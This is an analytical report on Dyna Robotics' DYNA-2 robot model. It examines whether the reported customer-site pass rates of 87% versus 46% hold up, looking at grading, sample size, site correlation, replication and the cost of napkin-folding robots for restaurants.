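Dyna evidently rebuilt DYNA-1 at least once before these tests and kept the name. The baseline version was built on Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba released in the autumn of 2025. The DYNA-1 robot that folded napkins for 24 hours in April 2025 and the one that began folding towels at Monster Laundry that summer must have used a different starting model.

gmagazine describes the baseline as Dyna's production VLA, which suggests that by 2026 customers were using a version built on Qwen3-VL-4B. That would make it a fair opponent, and a stronger one than the model of April 2025.

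The DYNA-1 in the test was probably not the exact model on customers' robots, though. The matched test required both models to have the same pre-training data, and a model used in laundries and hotels would also have learned from other data. Dyna most likely trained a new copy of the production design for the test. The 1.55 would then reflect the difference between the two designs. A customer who switched to DYNA-2 from a DYNA-1 that had learned from such additional data might see a smaller gain, or a larger one if the finished DYNA-2 is much better than the early version.

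It is also uncertain which version scored the 46% at customer sites.

### What other teams found

DreamZero, the WAM that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA from a pre-trained video model, is the most directly relevant to new places. They argue that VLAs struggle in new environments as well as with movements they weren't taught, such as untying a shoelace.

This supports Dyna's choice of design, but it concerns a harder problem than the one at Dyna's customer sites, where both models had already trained on the task. If the main strength of a WAM is making movements it wasn't trained on, it might have little advantage in folding a familiar napkin in an unfamiliar restaurant. But even a familiar fold requires a slightly different movement when the linen is stiffer or the table is lower, and a model that has learned how cloth behaves may adjust better.

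*Ego4WAM* (2026) supports Dyna's finding that unlabelled video helps, though success rates were low in its test on the robot benchmark RoboDojo. A WAM succeeded in 3.15% of attempts without any human video, and in 9.45% after pre-training on 15,000 hours of human video with no action labels. Adding a second stage with labels raised this to 10.78%. The second stage alone gave 6.42%, so the video-only stage helped more than the labelled one.

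The Chinese company JD found, as Dyna did, that robots keep improving with more human video. Its scores rose throughout the range it tested, from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours of video, according to topicqueue. Much of that range lies in the steep part of Dyna's curve, between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, so JD's result doesn't help settle what happens beyond 100,000 hours.

Yuan and colleagues ran the closest independent equivalent of Dyna's matched test. Their VLA started from the same model as DYNA-1, Qwen3-VL-4B, while their WAM started from the much larger 14-billion-parameter video model. They pre-trained both on about 1,850 hours of human video and 350 hours of robot data, then post-trained them for a simulated kitchen and tested each in 240 attempts at the kitchen tasks.

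The WAM succeeded 45.4% of the time and the VLA 43.8%, or 109 successes against 105. That ratio of 1.04 is far below 1.55. When Yuan and colleagues used only 1% of the human video, the WAM was again slightly ahead, at 39.6% to 38.3%. The additional video reduced the VLA's error in predicting wrist movement in the simulated kitchen by 14.6%, compared with 9.6% for the WAM. If that trend continued, a very large amount of labelled video would favour the VLA.

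Yuan and colleagues also found that human video reliably improved predictions of where the wrist would go, but not of how it would turn or what the fingers would do. This is consistent with a robot reaching the right part of the napkin and then gripping it badly. Dyna's bottle cap and lockbox key tasks depend on those finer movements. DYNA-2 managed both tasks, but only with far more video than Yuan and colleagues had.

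The main reason not to read their result as a refutation is that Dyna used more than 500 times as much human video. DYNA-2's error on robot recordings barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, so an experiment that stopped below 2,000 hours would have missed the sharp improvement that came later.

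## August 2026: the test at customer sites

Dyna post-trained DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 on the same budget, then tested both in its own buildings and at customer sites that neither model had seen. In Dyna's buildings, both models met the production criteria close to 100% of the time. At the customer sites, 87% of DYNA-2's results passed, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. This summary comes from gmagazine's account of Dyna's technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*.

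Both models could already do the job, so something about the move cost DYNA-1 more than 50 points and DYNA-2 about 13.

The graders were on-site operators who had no part in developing the models, according to gmagazine. This is a sensible precaution, since developers may grade their own model leniently. But "on-site operators" could mean the customer's employees or people Dyna sends to look after its robots. Nobody would expect a customer's employees to have helped develop the models, so the assurance makes more sense if some of the graders worked for Dyna. At least one customer, Monster Laundry, had a Dyna trainer on site for weeks.

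### What Dyna has disclosed

| | Dyna's release | gmagazine's account of the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates at the customer | 87% and 46% | 87% and 46% |
| Pass rates in-house | Not given | Near 100% for both |
| Training | "matched training steps and datasets" | Same post-training budget |
| Place | One customer deployment | Customer sites, number not given |
| Standard | "Quality" | Production criteria |
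| Graders | Not given | On-site operators outside model development |
| Speed | "production-level", no figure | Not given |
| Task, type of business, robot, number of attempts, details of the criteria, interventions, version of DYNA-2, whether graders knew which model was running | Not given | Not given |

Both models passed nearly every time in-house, whereas DYNA-2's mean score never rose above 53% on the 14 benchmark tasks, which include tying a rope and scooping food. The task tested at customer sites was therefore probably one that Dyna's robots already did for paying customers, such as folding towels or napkins. If so, the business may have been a hotel, restaurant or laundromat, since Dyna Robotics says DYNA-1 was already working in those places.

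Dyna used three kinds of robot body for the benchmark tasks: a pair of arms with simple grippers, the same arms with five-fingered hands, and a partly human-shaped prototype. The test at customer sites could have used the first or the third. It probably didn't use the five-fingered hands, because Jason Ma told the podcast Silicon Valley 101, in the interview TMTPost published in October, that they weren't mature enough to deploy.

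The customer probably set the standard. Dyna's release called the measure in its separate seven-task comparison a "customer-quality pass rate", and its DYNA-1 launch announcement, carried by finanzen.net, mentioned quality standards "set by clients". But a standard for towels could cover the seams, the size of the folded towel, the height of the pile or all of these. Nearly all of DYNA-1's towels might pass a rule about size alone, even if half would fail a strict rule about seams.

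It is hard to tell from the percentages how many attempts Dyna graded. If both models made the same number of attempts, each made at least 39, the smallest number that can give both 46% and 87% after rounding (18 passes for DYNA-1 and 34 for DYNA-2). Dyna may have graded thousands. A robot folding at the pace of the April 2025 napkin run would complete 39 attempts in just over an hour.

It also matters which version of DYNA-2 Dyna used at the customer sites, and this is unclear. gmagazine calls the model in the seven-task comparison an "early Dyna-2", but omits "early" when describing the customer sites. The omission may mean that Dyna used the finished model there, or it may just be shorthand. The finished model had learned from a million hours of human video, so if Dyna used it, DYNA-1 may have had much less pre-training. gmagazine reports only that the post-training budgets were equal,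 which could refer to hours of robot data, training steps or computing time.

Dyna's release listed the customer result among "head-to-head physical evaluations" with matched steps and datasets, which suggests that the comparison was more closely matched. However, Dyna may have written that description with the seven-task comparison in mind.

Blind grading would have been easy to arrange. An attendant could have mixed the towels from both models in one basket before inspection, and the grader could then have told the models apart only by folding style. A grader who knows that the robot is running the new software might be more willing to pass a towel with a seam that is slightly off. This could affect the pass rates a good deal if many towels were close to the pass threshold.

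The pass rate also doesn't measure how long the robot took. A robot that spent five minutes on each towel could have the same 87%. Dyna does claim that DYNA-2 works at "production-level speeds" at new sites, which is encouraging.

Help from staff can easily go unrecorded. Ortlieb, of the robotics start-up Ultra, told Manufacturing Dive that one of Ultra's earliest robots went to a customer without a keyboard, screen and mouse system, so the company had to rely on the customer for certain resets. If an attendant working for Dyna's customer freed a towel from the gripper and the robot then folded it neatly, the towel might have counted as a pass.

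### One deployment or several sites

The release attributes the two figures to "a zero-shot customer deployment", while gmagazine attributes them to "customer sites". Both could be accurate if one customer had several premises, as a hotel group or a chain of laundromats would, and Dyna counted them as a single deployment.

It could also be loose wording, because the release and the technical report disagree elsewhere. Dyna's release lists 15 benchmark tasks and 13 minutes of robot data for the bottle cap, but accounts of the technical report give 14 tasks and roughly ten minutes. Dyna is also inconsistent within the release about the number of sites, claiming good performance "across new deployment sites" a few paragraphs before reporting on one deployment.

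If the test used only one site, a single problem with the room, such as a lamp shining into the camera, could explain most of DYNA-1's failures. If it used four, the 46% average could come from pass rates of 95%, 60%, 20% and 9%. DYNA-1 would be usable at the first site and useless at the last, and the average would not be close to the rate at any site, so a customer would want to see the results for each one.

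### Finished, but below the standard

Dyna reported a 99.9% "task success rate" for both models in its real-world evaluations. It didn't define the term in the release, but DYNA-2 passed the quality standard 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1 in those evaluations, so success must mean only that the robot finished the task.

The 99.9% figure doesn't apply to every task Dyna's robots attempt. In precise manufacturing work, even DYNA-2 had a task success rate of only 80 to 90%.

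Suppose the 99.9% held at the customer too, and each model attempted 1,000 items:

| | DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and passed | 460 | 870 |
| Finished but rejected | 539 | 129 |
| Not finished | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the difference would be in the quality of the result. However, Dyna didn't report a completion rate for the customer, and it may have been lower in an unfamiliar room. If it was 95%, each model would have left 50 of 1,000 items unfinished. Poor quality would still account for 490 of DYNA-1's 540 failures (91%), but only 80 of DYNA-2's 130 (62%). It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that quality was DYNA-1's main problem, but less safe to conclude the same about DYNA-2.

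The 87% figure counts results, which may all come from one job repeated many times, so "87% of tasks completed correctly" is a poor description of it. "87% of tasks" suggests that the robot could do most of a list of different jobs, and "completed" suggests that it gave up on the other 13%. DYNA-1 needed someone to inspect the finished pile and refold the bad items, but a manager who read its 46% the same way would think it broke down on more than half its attempts, and might hire someone to stand beside it and rescue it.

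The phrase also makes DYNA-2 look worse than DYNA-1. A reader who remembers DYNA-1's 99.4% success rate in the napkin run could conclude that Dyna's robots had become less reliable in 16 months.

CFi.CN's *DYNA-2人形机器人模型发布成功率90% 产业链爆发在即* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 17 August, gives a 90% success rate for DYNA-2 in its headline. That figure appears to be the top of the range for the manufacturing work. The item correctly describes the rise from 46% to 87% as a zero-shot deployment pass rate, but anyone who reads the headline first will probably think 87% and 90% measure the same thing.

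Dyna's correction of the release did not clear this up. Dyna Robotics issued the first version at noon Eastern time on 10 August. The corrected version is marked 7:31 pm UTC, which is three and a half hours later if it was issued the same day. The notice at the top refers to "changes", and the note at the end refers only to "a minor text change". Neither identifies what changed, so there is no basis for connecting the correction with the pass rates.

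After the correction, the release still gives 15 tasks and 13 minutes, which don't match the technical report. The subheading also still contains the error "over 1 millions hours".

### From Dyna's building to the customer's room

Neither the release nor gmagazine's account explains why DYNA-1 lost so much quality at customer sites. Ma told Silicon Valley 101 that when robots can't yet do useful work, the problem is the model and the whole system around it, not a lack of legs or hands. He was talking about deployment in general, as he was when he mentioned programs competing for the robot's computer. The causes below are inferences from how such robots work and what people outside Dyna have reported.

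DoNews' *Motus2如何让世界模型形成反馈闭环* (2026) gives a likely explanation. Some VLAs perform very well in training but fail in a new place because they have overfitted to the object positions, lighting and robot posture in their training data. The article introduces a competing world model, so it may emphasize the weaknesses of VLAs, but overfitting is a familiar problem in machine learning.

If the near corner of the napkin always lay about 30 centimetres from the robot in Dyna's building, a model could learn either to find the corner or simply to reach 30 centimetres forward. Both methods would produce equally good folds there, so in-house tests could not distinguish them. In a restaurant where the pile lay 32 centimetres away, a model that had learned the fixed reach would close the gripper two centimetres short. A model can therefore pass nearly every time in-house and fail more than half the time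 elsewhere.

Small differences in height can have a similar effect. Take a camera 60 centimetres above the table, looking straight down, and a napkin corner 20 centimetres to one side of the point below it. If the customer's table is three centimetres lower, the corner appears slightly closer to the middle of the picture:

20 × 60 / 63 ≈ 19

A model that had learned distances at the old height would reach 19 centimetres out and miss the corner by about one centimetre. Turning the camera by one degree shifts the picture by about the same amount. Either error alone could spoil a fold if the rule requires the edges to line up within a centimetre.

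A good model should correct much of this. As the gripper descends, a wrist camera shows the corner up close, and the model can adjust its next chunk of movements. Engineers may also have measured the camera's position before the test started, since "zero-shot" rules out training data from the site but not ordinary set-up. In 2025 SiliconANGLE reported that robots running DYNA-1 needed less manual reconfiguration than usual in a new place, which implies they still needed some.

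The edge of a white napkin on a white tablecloth is visible mainly because of its shadow, and light from a bright window can remove that shadow or add one that looks like a second edge. At a panel on warehouse robots, summarised by the data company Encord in *What Does It Actually Take to Trust a Robot in Production?*, one speaker advised assuming that a model isn't good enough even when its test scores look good. His examples were a worker walking past the sensor with a torch and lighting in a new building that differs subtly from the lighting in the training data.

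Adjusting the cameras can't solve the problems caused by the cloth itself. Starched linen springs open after a fold, and a worn towel sags before the gripper has lifted it clear of the table. A customer's staff may also stack things less neatly than Dyna's engineers do, so edges stick together or the pile leans. DYNA-1 could recover from picking up two towels at once, as it did at Monster Laundry, but a towel dropped and picked up again is more crumpled when the next fold starts. The robot would still finish folding it, which fits a high completion rate and a low pass rate.

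Salesforce Ventures, an investor in Dyna, says a laboratory can't reproduce irregular objects, shifting layouts and constant contact with people. Some conditions are also hard to anticipate. A developer named Merel told Manufacturing Dive about a robot that mostly coped with different floors, but a rough, high-friction carpet in one office interfered with how it got up and moved around. His team then bought a selection of carpets to find out which caused the most trouble.

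Robotics Center's *The Lab-to-Production Gap*, a guide for companies that deploy robots, estimates as a rule of thumb that changes in light, wear on the robot, variation in the objects and a rearranged workspace each reduce performance by 5 to 20%. If the effects multiply, three changes of 20% would take a robot from 100% to 51%, and a fourth would take it to 41%. DYNA-1's 46% pass rate is between those two figures, so several unfamiliar features in an ordinary room could be enough to explain it.

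DYNA-2's much higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that the change of room affected it less. Suppose the standard allows an error of 10 millimetres, and that DYNA-1 is usually off by 8 in-house and DYNA-2 by 4, so both pass. If the new room adds 4 millimetres to each error, DYNA-1 is off by 12 and fails, while DYNA-2, which started further below the limit, is off by 8 and still passes.

The in-house pass rates can't show such a margin because both are close to 100%. Measurements in millimetres, taken in-house and at customer sites, would show it. A customer has little reason to care whether the improvement comes from precise folding or good adaptation, since both produce more acceptable napkins. The difference is relevant to Dyna's claim that human video teaches a robot to cope with new surroundings.

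Part of the fall may also come from the grading. If Dyna's own staff graded the in-house results and stricter people graded those at the customer, both models' pass rates would fall even if they folded just as well. Stricter grading would also hurt DYNA-1 more if its folds were closer to the minimum needed to pass.

Teams usually address these problems by recording what goes wrong at the site and retraining, which the speaker on Encord's panel said his team does continuously. Lindon Gao has told The Robot Report that Dyna's models improve with each customer deployment. In a zero-shot test, neither model could be retrained this way. DYNA-1 would probably have improved with local training, as it did at Monster Laundry. DYNA-2 had less room to improve, so the gap between them might well have been smaller after a few weeks on site.

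## How much the 87% and 46% figures can show

DYNA-2's pass rate of 87% was 41 percentage points higher than DYNA-1's 46%, or 41 more acceptable results in every 100. A 41% increase, by contrast, would have raised DYNA-1's rate only to 65%. DYNA-2 passed 1.9 times as often as DYNA-1 and had about a quarter as many rejects, 13 in 100 compared with 54.

The ratio of the pass rates, 1.9, is useful for comparing output. If the two models work at the same speed, a hotel that needs a fixed number of good napkins gets them in a little over half the time with DYNA-2. The reject rates are more useful for staffing, because someone has to refold the rejected napkins. The 41-point difference is useful for statistical comparison, because its margin of error is easy to calculate.

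Ratios are also hard to compare between tests, because the better the weaker model does, the less room there is for a high ratio. The ratio was 1.9 at the customer and 1.55 in Dyna's separate seven-task comparison, but Dyna hasn't published the pass rates behind the 1.55, so the difference may not mean that DYNA-2's advantage grows at new sites.

### If each model made 100 attempts

Dyna Robotics gave no number of attempts, so any margin of error has to start from an invented one. The usual 95% interval for the gap between two pass rates, p₁ and p₂, with n attempts per model, is:

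(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 attempts per model, the margin of error for the gap between the two pass rates is 1.96 × √(0.00113 + 0.00248), or about 12 percentage points. If Dyna repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

| Hypothetical attempts per model | Margin on the 41-point gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|
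| 30 | ±22 points | 19 to 63 |
| 100 | ±12 points | 29 to 53 |
| 500 | ±5 points | 36 to 46 |

Thirty attempts per model is below the minimum of 39 for equal numbers of attempts, but even then the interval for the gap is well above zero. If each model made at least 39 attempts and the attempts were independent, two equally good models would show a gap this large by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

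The two models may not have had the same number of trials. DYNA-2 could have passed 13 of 15 and DYNA-1 six of 13, which would give the same percentages, with a margin of error of about 32 points on the difference. It seems unlikely that Dyna would publicize results from only 28 napkins, but readers can't rule it out without a count of the trials.

### Why 500 attempts can be worth 46

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at one site share a table, a lamp, a supply of linen and perhaps a grader. If the robot spoils the hundredth napkin for the same reason as the first, the last 99 attempts add very little evidence about other sites.

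Attempts also affect each other directly. A badly folded towel makes the pile lean, and the next towel slides off. Similarly, in the industrial robot benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from the state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that counting such jobs as independent would make results look more certain than they are. It recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence, though the usual corrections can be unreliable when there are only a few runs.

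Statisticians describe how alike the results from one site are with a within-site correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the site makes no difference and 1 if every attempt at a site has the same result. With m attempts at each site, the total number of attempts N carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose Dyna tested each model 100 times at each of five sites, and the correlation between results at the same site (ρ) was 0.1. The 500 attempts per model would then give a pass rate about as precise as one from 46 independent attempts (500 / 10.9).

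With a correlation of 0.1, DYNA-1's true pass rate at a site would typically be about 16 percentage points above or below its average, and DYNA-2's about 11. Differences of that size between a tidy hotel laundry and a cramped restaurant wouldn't be surprising.

For the five sites themselves, the correct sample size is the original 500 attempts, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 5 points. A claim about sites in general has to use the adjusted figure of 46 attempts, which gives a margin of about 17 points. Five sites are also too few to measure the variation between sites well. The standard allowance for this raises the margin to about 25 points, so the gap at sites in general could be anywhere from 16 to 66 points.

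That calculation assumes that a site that is hard for one model is no more likely to be hard for the other. If both models did worse at the same sites, some of the variation would cancel out and the margin would be narrower. Results for each site would show whether this happened. They would also show whether DYNA-2 did better at all five sites, which would happen only about once in 32 tests if the models were equally good.

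Folding more napkins at the same sites adds little information. With ρ at 0.1, attempts at five sites can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent attempts, however many napkins the robots fold at each. The same 500 attempts spread over 50 sites, ten at each, would be equivalent to about 263 independent attempts.

The release's phrase "a zero-shot customer deployment" suggests that there was only one site. If so, its results would be worth fewer than ten independent attempts as evidence about other sites. They also couldn't be used to calculate ρ, because that requires knowing how much results differ between sites. The 41-point gap could be very precise for that customer and still poorly predict the gap at the next one.

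### Dyna ran the test and chose what to publish

Dyna wanted DYNA-2 to do well, and it decided which results to announce. The company also designed, ran and scored the benchmark tasks itself, as topicqueue notes.

The graders reportedly took no part in developing the models, which partly addresses the concern that they were biased. If the models were really equal, both would have a true pass rate of about 66.5%, and the graders would have wrongly passed about 20 of every 100 results from DYNA-2 and wrongly rejected about 20 of every 100 from DYNA-1. That many errors seems unlikely for a judgement as simple as whether a napkin is straight. A smaller bias is more plausible, but if the graders made five such mistakes per 100 in each direction, the true gap would still be 31 points.

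Independent grading doesn't correct for a company's choice of which results to publish. Suppose Dyna compared the models at five customers, and DYNA-2's lead in pass rate averaged 20 percentage points with a standard deviation of 18. The largest of the five leads would be about 41 points on average. If Dyna published only that result, the figure would be accurate, but readers would expect about twice the usual improvement.

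There is no evidence that Dyna did this, and some of what it published was unflattering. For example, the version of DYNA-2 trained on the most human video had the best score on only 9 of the 14 benchmark tasks. The 46% is also unflattering, because customers were using DYNA-1 when Dyna announced the figure. But Dyna reported one customer comparison in the release and didn't say whether there were others.

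### Nobody else can repeat it

Dyna has published no weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), code or training data for DYNA-2. According to topicqueue, outsiders can check one part of its research because 27 of the 39 recorded robot tasks come from a public dataset, xdof ABC. Another team could train its own model on human video and see whether the error on those recordings falls as the amount of video grows. If the error fell, Dyna's claim about human video would be much stronger, but the only evidence for the customer result would still be Dyna's own report.

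A case in the same issue of topicqueue shows why outside checks matter. Someone rebuilt LeWorldModel, a world model from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for about $25. The original paper and its published code turned out to specify different test procedures. The team's own checkpoint scored 14% under one and 84% under the other. A further change to only how the test set the model's goal lowered the score to 8%. These differences could be found because the weights and code were public.

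Dyna's pass rates could depend heavily on details such as how far apart the rules allow a napkin's edges to be. The gap between the two rates is safer to rely on than either percentage alone, if both models were tested under the same rules. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) similarly puts more weight on how its models compared with each other than on their absolute success rates, because researchers can easily raise or lower those rates by making a task easier or harder.

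But the gap also depends on how difficult the test is. Both models would pass nearly every napkin under a very loose standard, as they did in Dyna's buildings, and both would fail under an impossibly strict one. The Toyota team aimed for success rates around 50%, where a difference between models is easiest to see, and DYNA-1's 46% is close to that target. The customer test could therefore separate two models that looked the same in-house, but a different standard could produce a gap larger or smaller than 41 points.

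Jason Ma's view that real deployment is the only evaluation that counts makes replication harder, because another laboratory can't use a hotel's laundry room the way it can use a benchmark. Dyna could rerun the test if it kept the checkpoints, since those were trained without data from the site. A customer could also run a new version of the test, without access to the weights, by counting each model's rejects for a few days.

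### The sites may not be typical

Dyna's customers are businesses that chose to install a robot and that Dyna agreed to supply. Their sites probably have more room, steadier work and more patient staff than the average business. This matters more for the 87% than for the gap between the two models, because an easy site helps both. Even so, DYNA-1's 46% pass rate suggests that the test wasn't easy.

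Selection could also work the other way, because a company has good reason to try a new model where the old one performs poorly. The improvement would then be real for that customer, but larger than other customers should expect.

The best evidence on how much the test location matters comes from *RoboArena* (2025). Its evaluators compared pairs of robot models in tasks and surroundings they chose themselves, without knowing which model was which. They made 612 comparisons of seven models across seven academic institutions, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later project on the same problem. The ranking from these comparisons agreed better with a ranking from exhaustive testing than the results of a conventional test at one fixed site did.

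RoboArena used only one type of robot arm, and because evaluators chose their own tasks, it is hard to tell which feature of a room caused a failure. It also ranked seven models, some of which may have performed about equally well, while Dyna compared only two, with a large gap between them. Testing at a second site could easily change the size of that gap but would probably not reverse the order of Dyna's two models.

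### How researchers test robot models

The Toyota team's study is a good standard for a careful comparison. It compared models pre-trained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations with models trained from scratch on a single task. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and condition, and the operators didn't know which model was controlling the robot. The team also controlled the starting positions, checked the reliability of the human scoring and published the uncertainty around each success rate. After the tests, it found and disclosed an error in how it had prepared the pre-training data.

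In its simulation tests on tasks that the pre-training had included, the pre-trained models were clearly better than the single-task models on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. Two models can therefore perform similarly in familiar conditions and very differently in unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern Dyna reported. This gives Dyna's result only limited support, because the Toyota team was testing the value of pre-training, not world-action models. The advantage also didn't obviously widen on real robots, where it was clear on two of three tasks under normal conditions and two of five under changed ones.

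The order of the trials matters as well as the blinding. If a robot runs DYNA-1 one week and DYNA-2 the next, DYNA-2 may benefit from a new gripper or cloudier weather. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune robot models, the researchers ran every model from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. Any drift in the lighting, the robot's wear or the operator's attention then affected all the models about equally.

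Matching the starting positions also allows a more precise comparison. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their own attempts, tested competing models from the same 50 starting positions, none of which had appeared in training. It compared them using McNemar's test, which counts only the positions where one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 each folded the same 100 napkins. If both passed on 44, both failed on 11, DYNA-2 alone passed on 43, and DYNA-1 alone passed on 2, the pass rates would be 87% for DYNA-2 and 46% for DYNA-1. Two equally good models would almost never produce a split as uneven as 43 to 2.

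Mulligan also released video of every attempt in its comparisons, with each attempt's outcome and starting position, so that readers could check the scoring.

A laundry can't lay out every towel exactly the same way twice, but an attendant could randomly divide a cartload of dry towels between the two models, so that neither is likely to get a much easier set.

Dyna's test was more realistic than those in these studies, none of which had a robot working to a paying customer's production standard. Dyna also reportedly kept its developers away from the grading. It has not said whether the test used blinding, random order or matched starting conditions, and it has not reported the number of attempts or an uncertainty interval.

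Dyna's omissions are fairly common in robotics research. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials their success rates were based on. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition. Few of those papers, however, were also sales material.

Dyna probably has the missing counts of attempts and passes for each site. In the interview that TMTPost published, Ma said that Dyna pays attention to observability every time it updates a robot or a model. A company that monitors its robots this closely should be able to publish the counts without naming the customers.

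A more rigorous test would not need many more napkins. If the true pass rates are close to 87% and 46%, about 20 independent attempts per model would detect the difference roughly four times in five. Researchers could stop even earlier if the evidence is strong enough, provided they use a statistical method designed for checking results as they arrive. If they instead run an ordinary test after every napkin and stop at the first statistically significant result, they will find differences that aren't there.

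*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one such method and tries it on data from more than 4,500 real robot attempts. It needed up to 70% fewer attempts than methods that fix the number in advance, and up to 50% fewer than methods that record only success or failure. The second reduction comes from using finer scores. For a napkin, a grader could record how many millimetres the edges are out, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. Getting the two models into more buildings would be the expensive part of a better test.

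## August to December 2026: paid work after the test

Dyna began rolling out its robots at the dumpling chain Din Tai Fung in late August 2026, about two weeks after it announced DYNA-2. The rollout followed a pilot that started in 2025. Dyna said the system produced 1,590 table-ready napkins per shift and had passed the minimum return on investment the restaurant group required.

Early runs had produced only about 480 folded napkins in an 18-hour shift, against a target of 1,500, according to Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*. Faisal doesn't name the customer, but it was very probably Din Tai Fung, because the target closely fits a later count of 1,590 there.

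| Run | Napkins | Hours | Napkins per hour | Seconds per napkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1's run of April 2025 | 850 | 24 | 35 | 102 |
| Early customer runs | 480 | 18 | 27 | 135 |
| Target | 1,500 | 18 | 83 | 43 |
| Output at the rollout | 1,590 | 18 (assumed) | 88 | 41 |

At 88 napkins an hour, a single robot at Din Tai Fung would be two and a half times as fast as in the April 2025 run. It would also be about 50% faster than a person, since Jason Ma's figures for that run imply that a person folded about 59 an hour. Either the robot improved greatly, or the restaurant's napkins need fewer than the four folds Pierce described for the April run, or more than one robot shared the shift.

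The rise from 480 to 1,590 is a safer comparison because the customer and the fold were probably the same. It is a 3.3-fold increase if the shift stayed at 18 hours.

This can't simply be credited to DYNA-2, because the pilot must have begun with DYNA-1 and Faisal doesn't identify the model behind the later figure. A pilot lasting many months would also almost certainly have supplied training data. If it did, DYNA-2 can't have reached its 87% pass rate at the pilot restaurant, though it could have done so at another restaurant in the chain.

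In an interview summarised in Briefly's *The CEOs of Din Tai Fung think robots would ruin their iconic soup dumplings*, the chain's chief executives said that machine-made dumplings meant "sacrificing heavily on the quality". They do use a small robot in New York to carry takeout bags from the kitchen to the front. Folding napkins is closer to carrying bags than to making an 18-fold dumpling, but a chain this particular about quality is a good test of whether the napkin folds are neat enough.

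Dyna's machines also fold towels for the hotel chain Best Western, according to Faisal, who doesn't say how many hotels use them, how many towels they fold or how many are rejected.

### What Dyna charges

Dyna rents out its robots. Customers make one monthly payment per robot, which covers the hardware, software, maintenance and new versions of the model, according to a profile of Dyna by the research firm Sacra. In Sacra's *Dyna's RaaS Sells Labor Not Hardware*, the firm argues that this turns a purchase into a staffing decision, because a manager can compare the robot's bill with the wages of one or more workers. (RaaS stands for "robots as a service".)

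The amount isn't public, but other companies' fees give a range. The burger chain White Castle reportedly pays about $3,000 a month for Flippy 2, a robot arm for the frying station, plus $5,000 for installation, according to Sacra's *RaaS Makes Restaurant Automation Deployable*. Sacra's *CapEx to OpEx Robot Rental Model* puts the fee for Locus's mobile warehouse robots at about $2,000 a month. A laundry-folding robot for the home has the lowest fee of the three, at $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. Flippy is the closest match because it is an arm that does one repetitive job in a restaurant.

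Lindon Gao told the trade magazine PlanetLaundry that the biggest hurdle was "mindset", because many operators assume robots cost too much. Fortune (2025) was more doubtful about whether small and medium-sized businesses would find robots a better investment than people. The answer depends on the pass rate and other numbers that a manager can work out.

### The cost of a good napkin

A 46% pass rate means 540 rejects in 1,000 attempts, and an 87% rate means 130. If the robot must redo its rejects, it needs an average of about 2.2 attempts (1/0.46) per good napkin at the lower rate and 1.15 at the higher one.

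A robot with a production target has more time for each attempt if its pass rate is higher. To finish 1,500 good napkins in 18 hours, it has about 20 seconds per attempt at a 46% pass rate and 38 seconds at 87%. Both figures assume that a napkin that fails once is no more likely than any other to fail on the next attempt, which is optimistic if its hem is crooked.

A person would probably refold the rejects while checking the pile. Suppose a restaurant folds 1,500 napkins a day, or 45,000 a month, and pays $3,000 a month for a robot, the same as for Flippy. Suppose an attendant costs $24 an hour including payroll taxes. The attendant takes 20 seconds to fold a napkin, 3 seconds to check one and 25 seconds to redo a bad one, because it has to be shaken out first. These wages and times are assumptions, not Din Tai Fung's figures.

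At $24 an hour, the robot's fee would buy 125 hours of the attendant's time, or 10 seconds for each napkin. Every cost can then be put in seconds of paid work:

| Cost per napkin, in seconds of the attendant's time | By hand | Robot at 46% | Robot at 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 20 | – | – |
| Robot fee | – | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | – | 3 | 3 |
| Refolding rejects | – | 13.5 | 3.25 |
| Total | 20 | 26.5 | 16.25 |
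| Total per month | $6,000 | $7,950 | $4,875 |

On these numbers, the restaurant would lose $1,950 a month with DYNA-1, at a 46% pass rate, and save $1,125 a month with DYNA-2, at 87%.

The pass rate at which the robot starts to pay is:

p* = 1 − (h − i − f) / r

Here h is the time to fold by hand, i the time to check, f the fee expressed as time and r the time to refold a reject. With the values above, p* is 1 − (20 − 3 − 10)/25, or 72%.

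Small changes in the fee or the checking time move this threshold a long way:

| Checking time per napkin | Fee of $2,000 | Fee of $3,000 | Fee of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% | 73% |
| 3 seconds | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| 5 seconds | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| 7 seconds | 75% | 88% | Never pays |

At a fee of $3,000, a robot with an 87% pass rate stops saving money once checking takes more than 6.75 seconds per napkin. A glance at the side of a pile can reveal a crooked edge in a second or less. Picking up each napkin, turning it over, feeling for a second one folded inside and putting it back could easily take seven seconds. The attendant would then be handling all 1,500 napkins again, which is most of the work the restaurant rented the robot to avoid.

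Skipping the check isn't a good option either, because 195 bad napkins would reach the tables every day. At a 99% pass rate there would be 15, and a manager might check only one napkin in ten, which would raise the monthly saving from $1,125 to about $2,800. Much of the value of a very high pass rate therefore comes from needing less checking.

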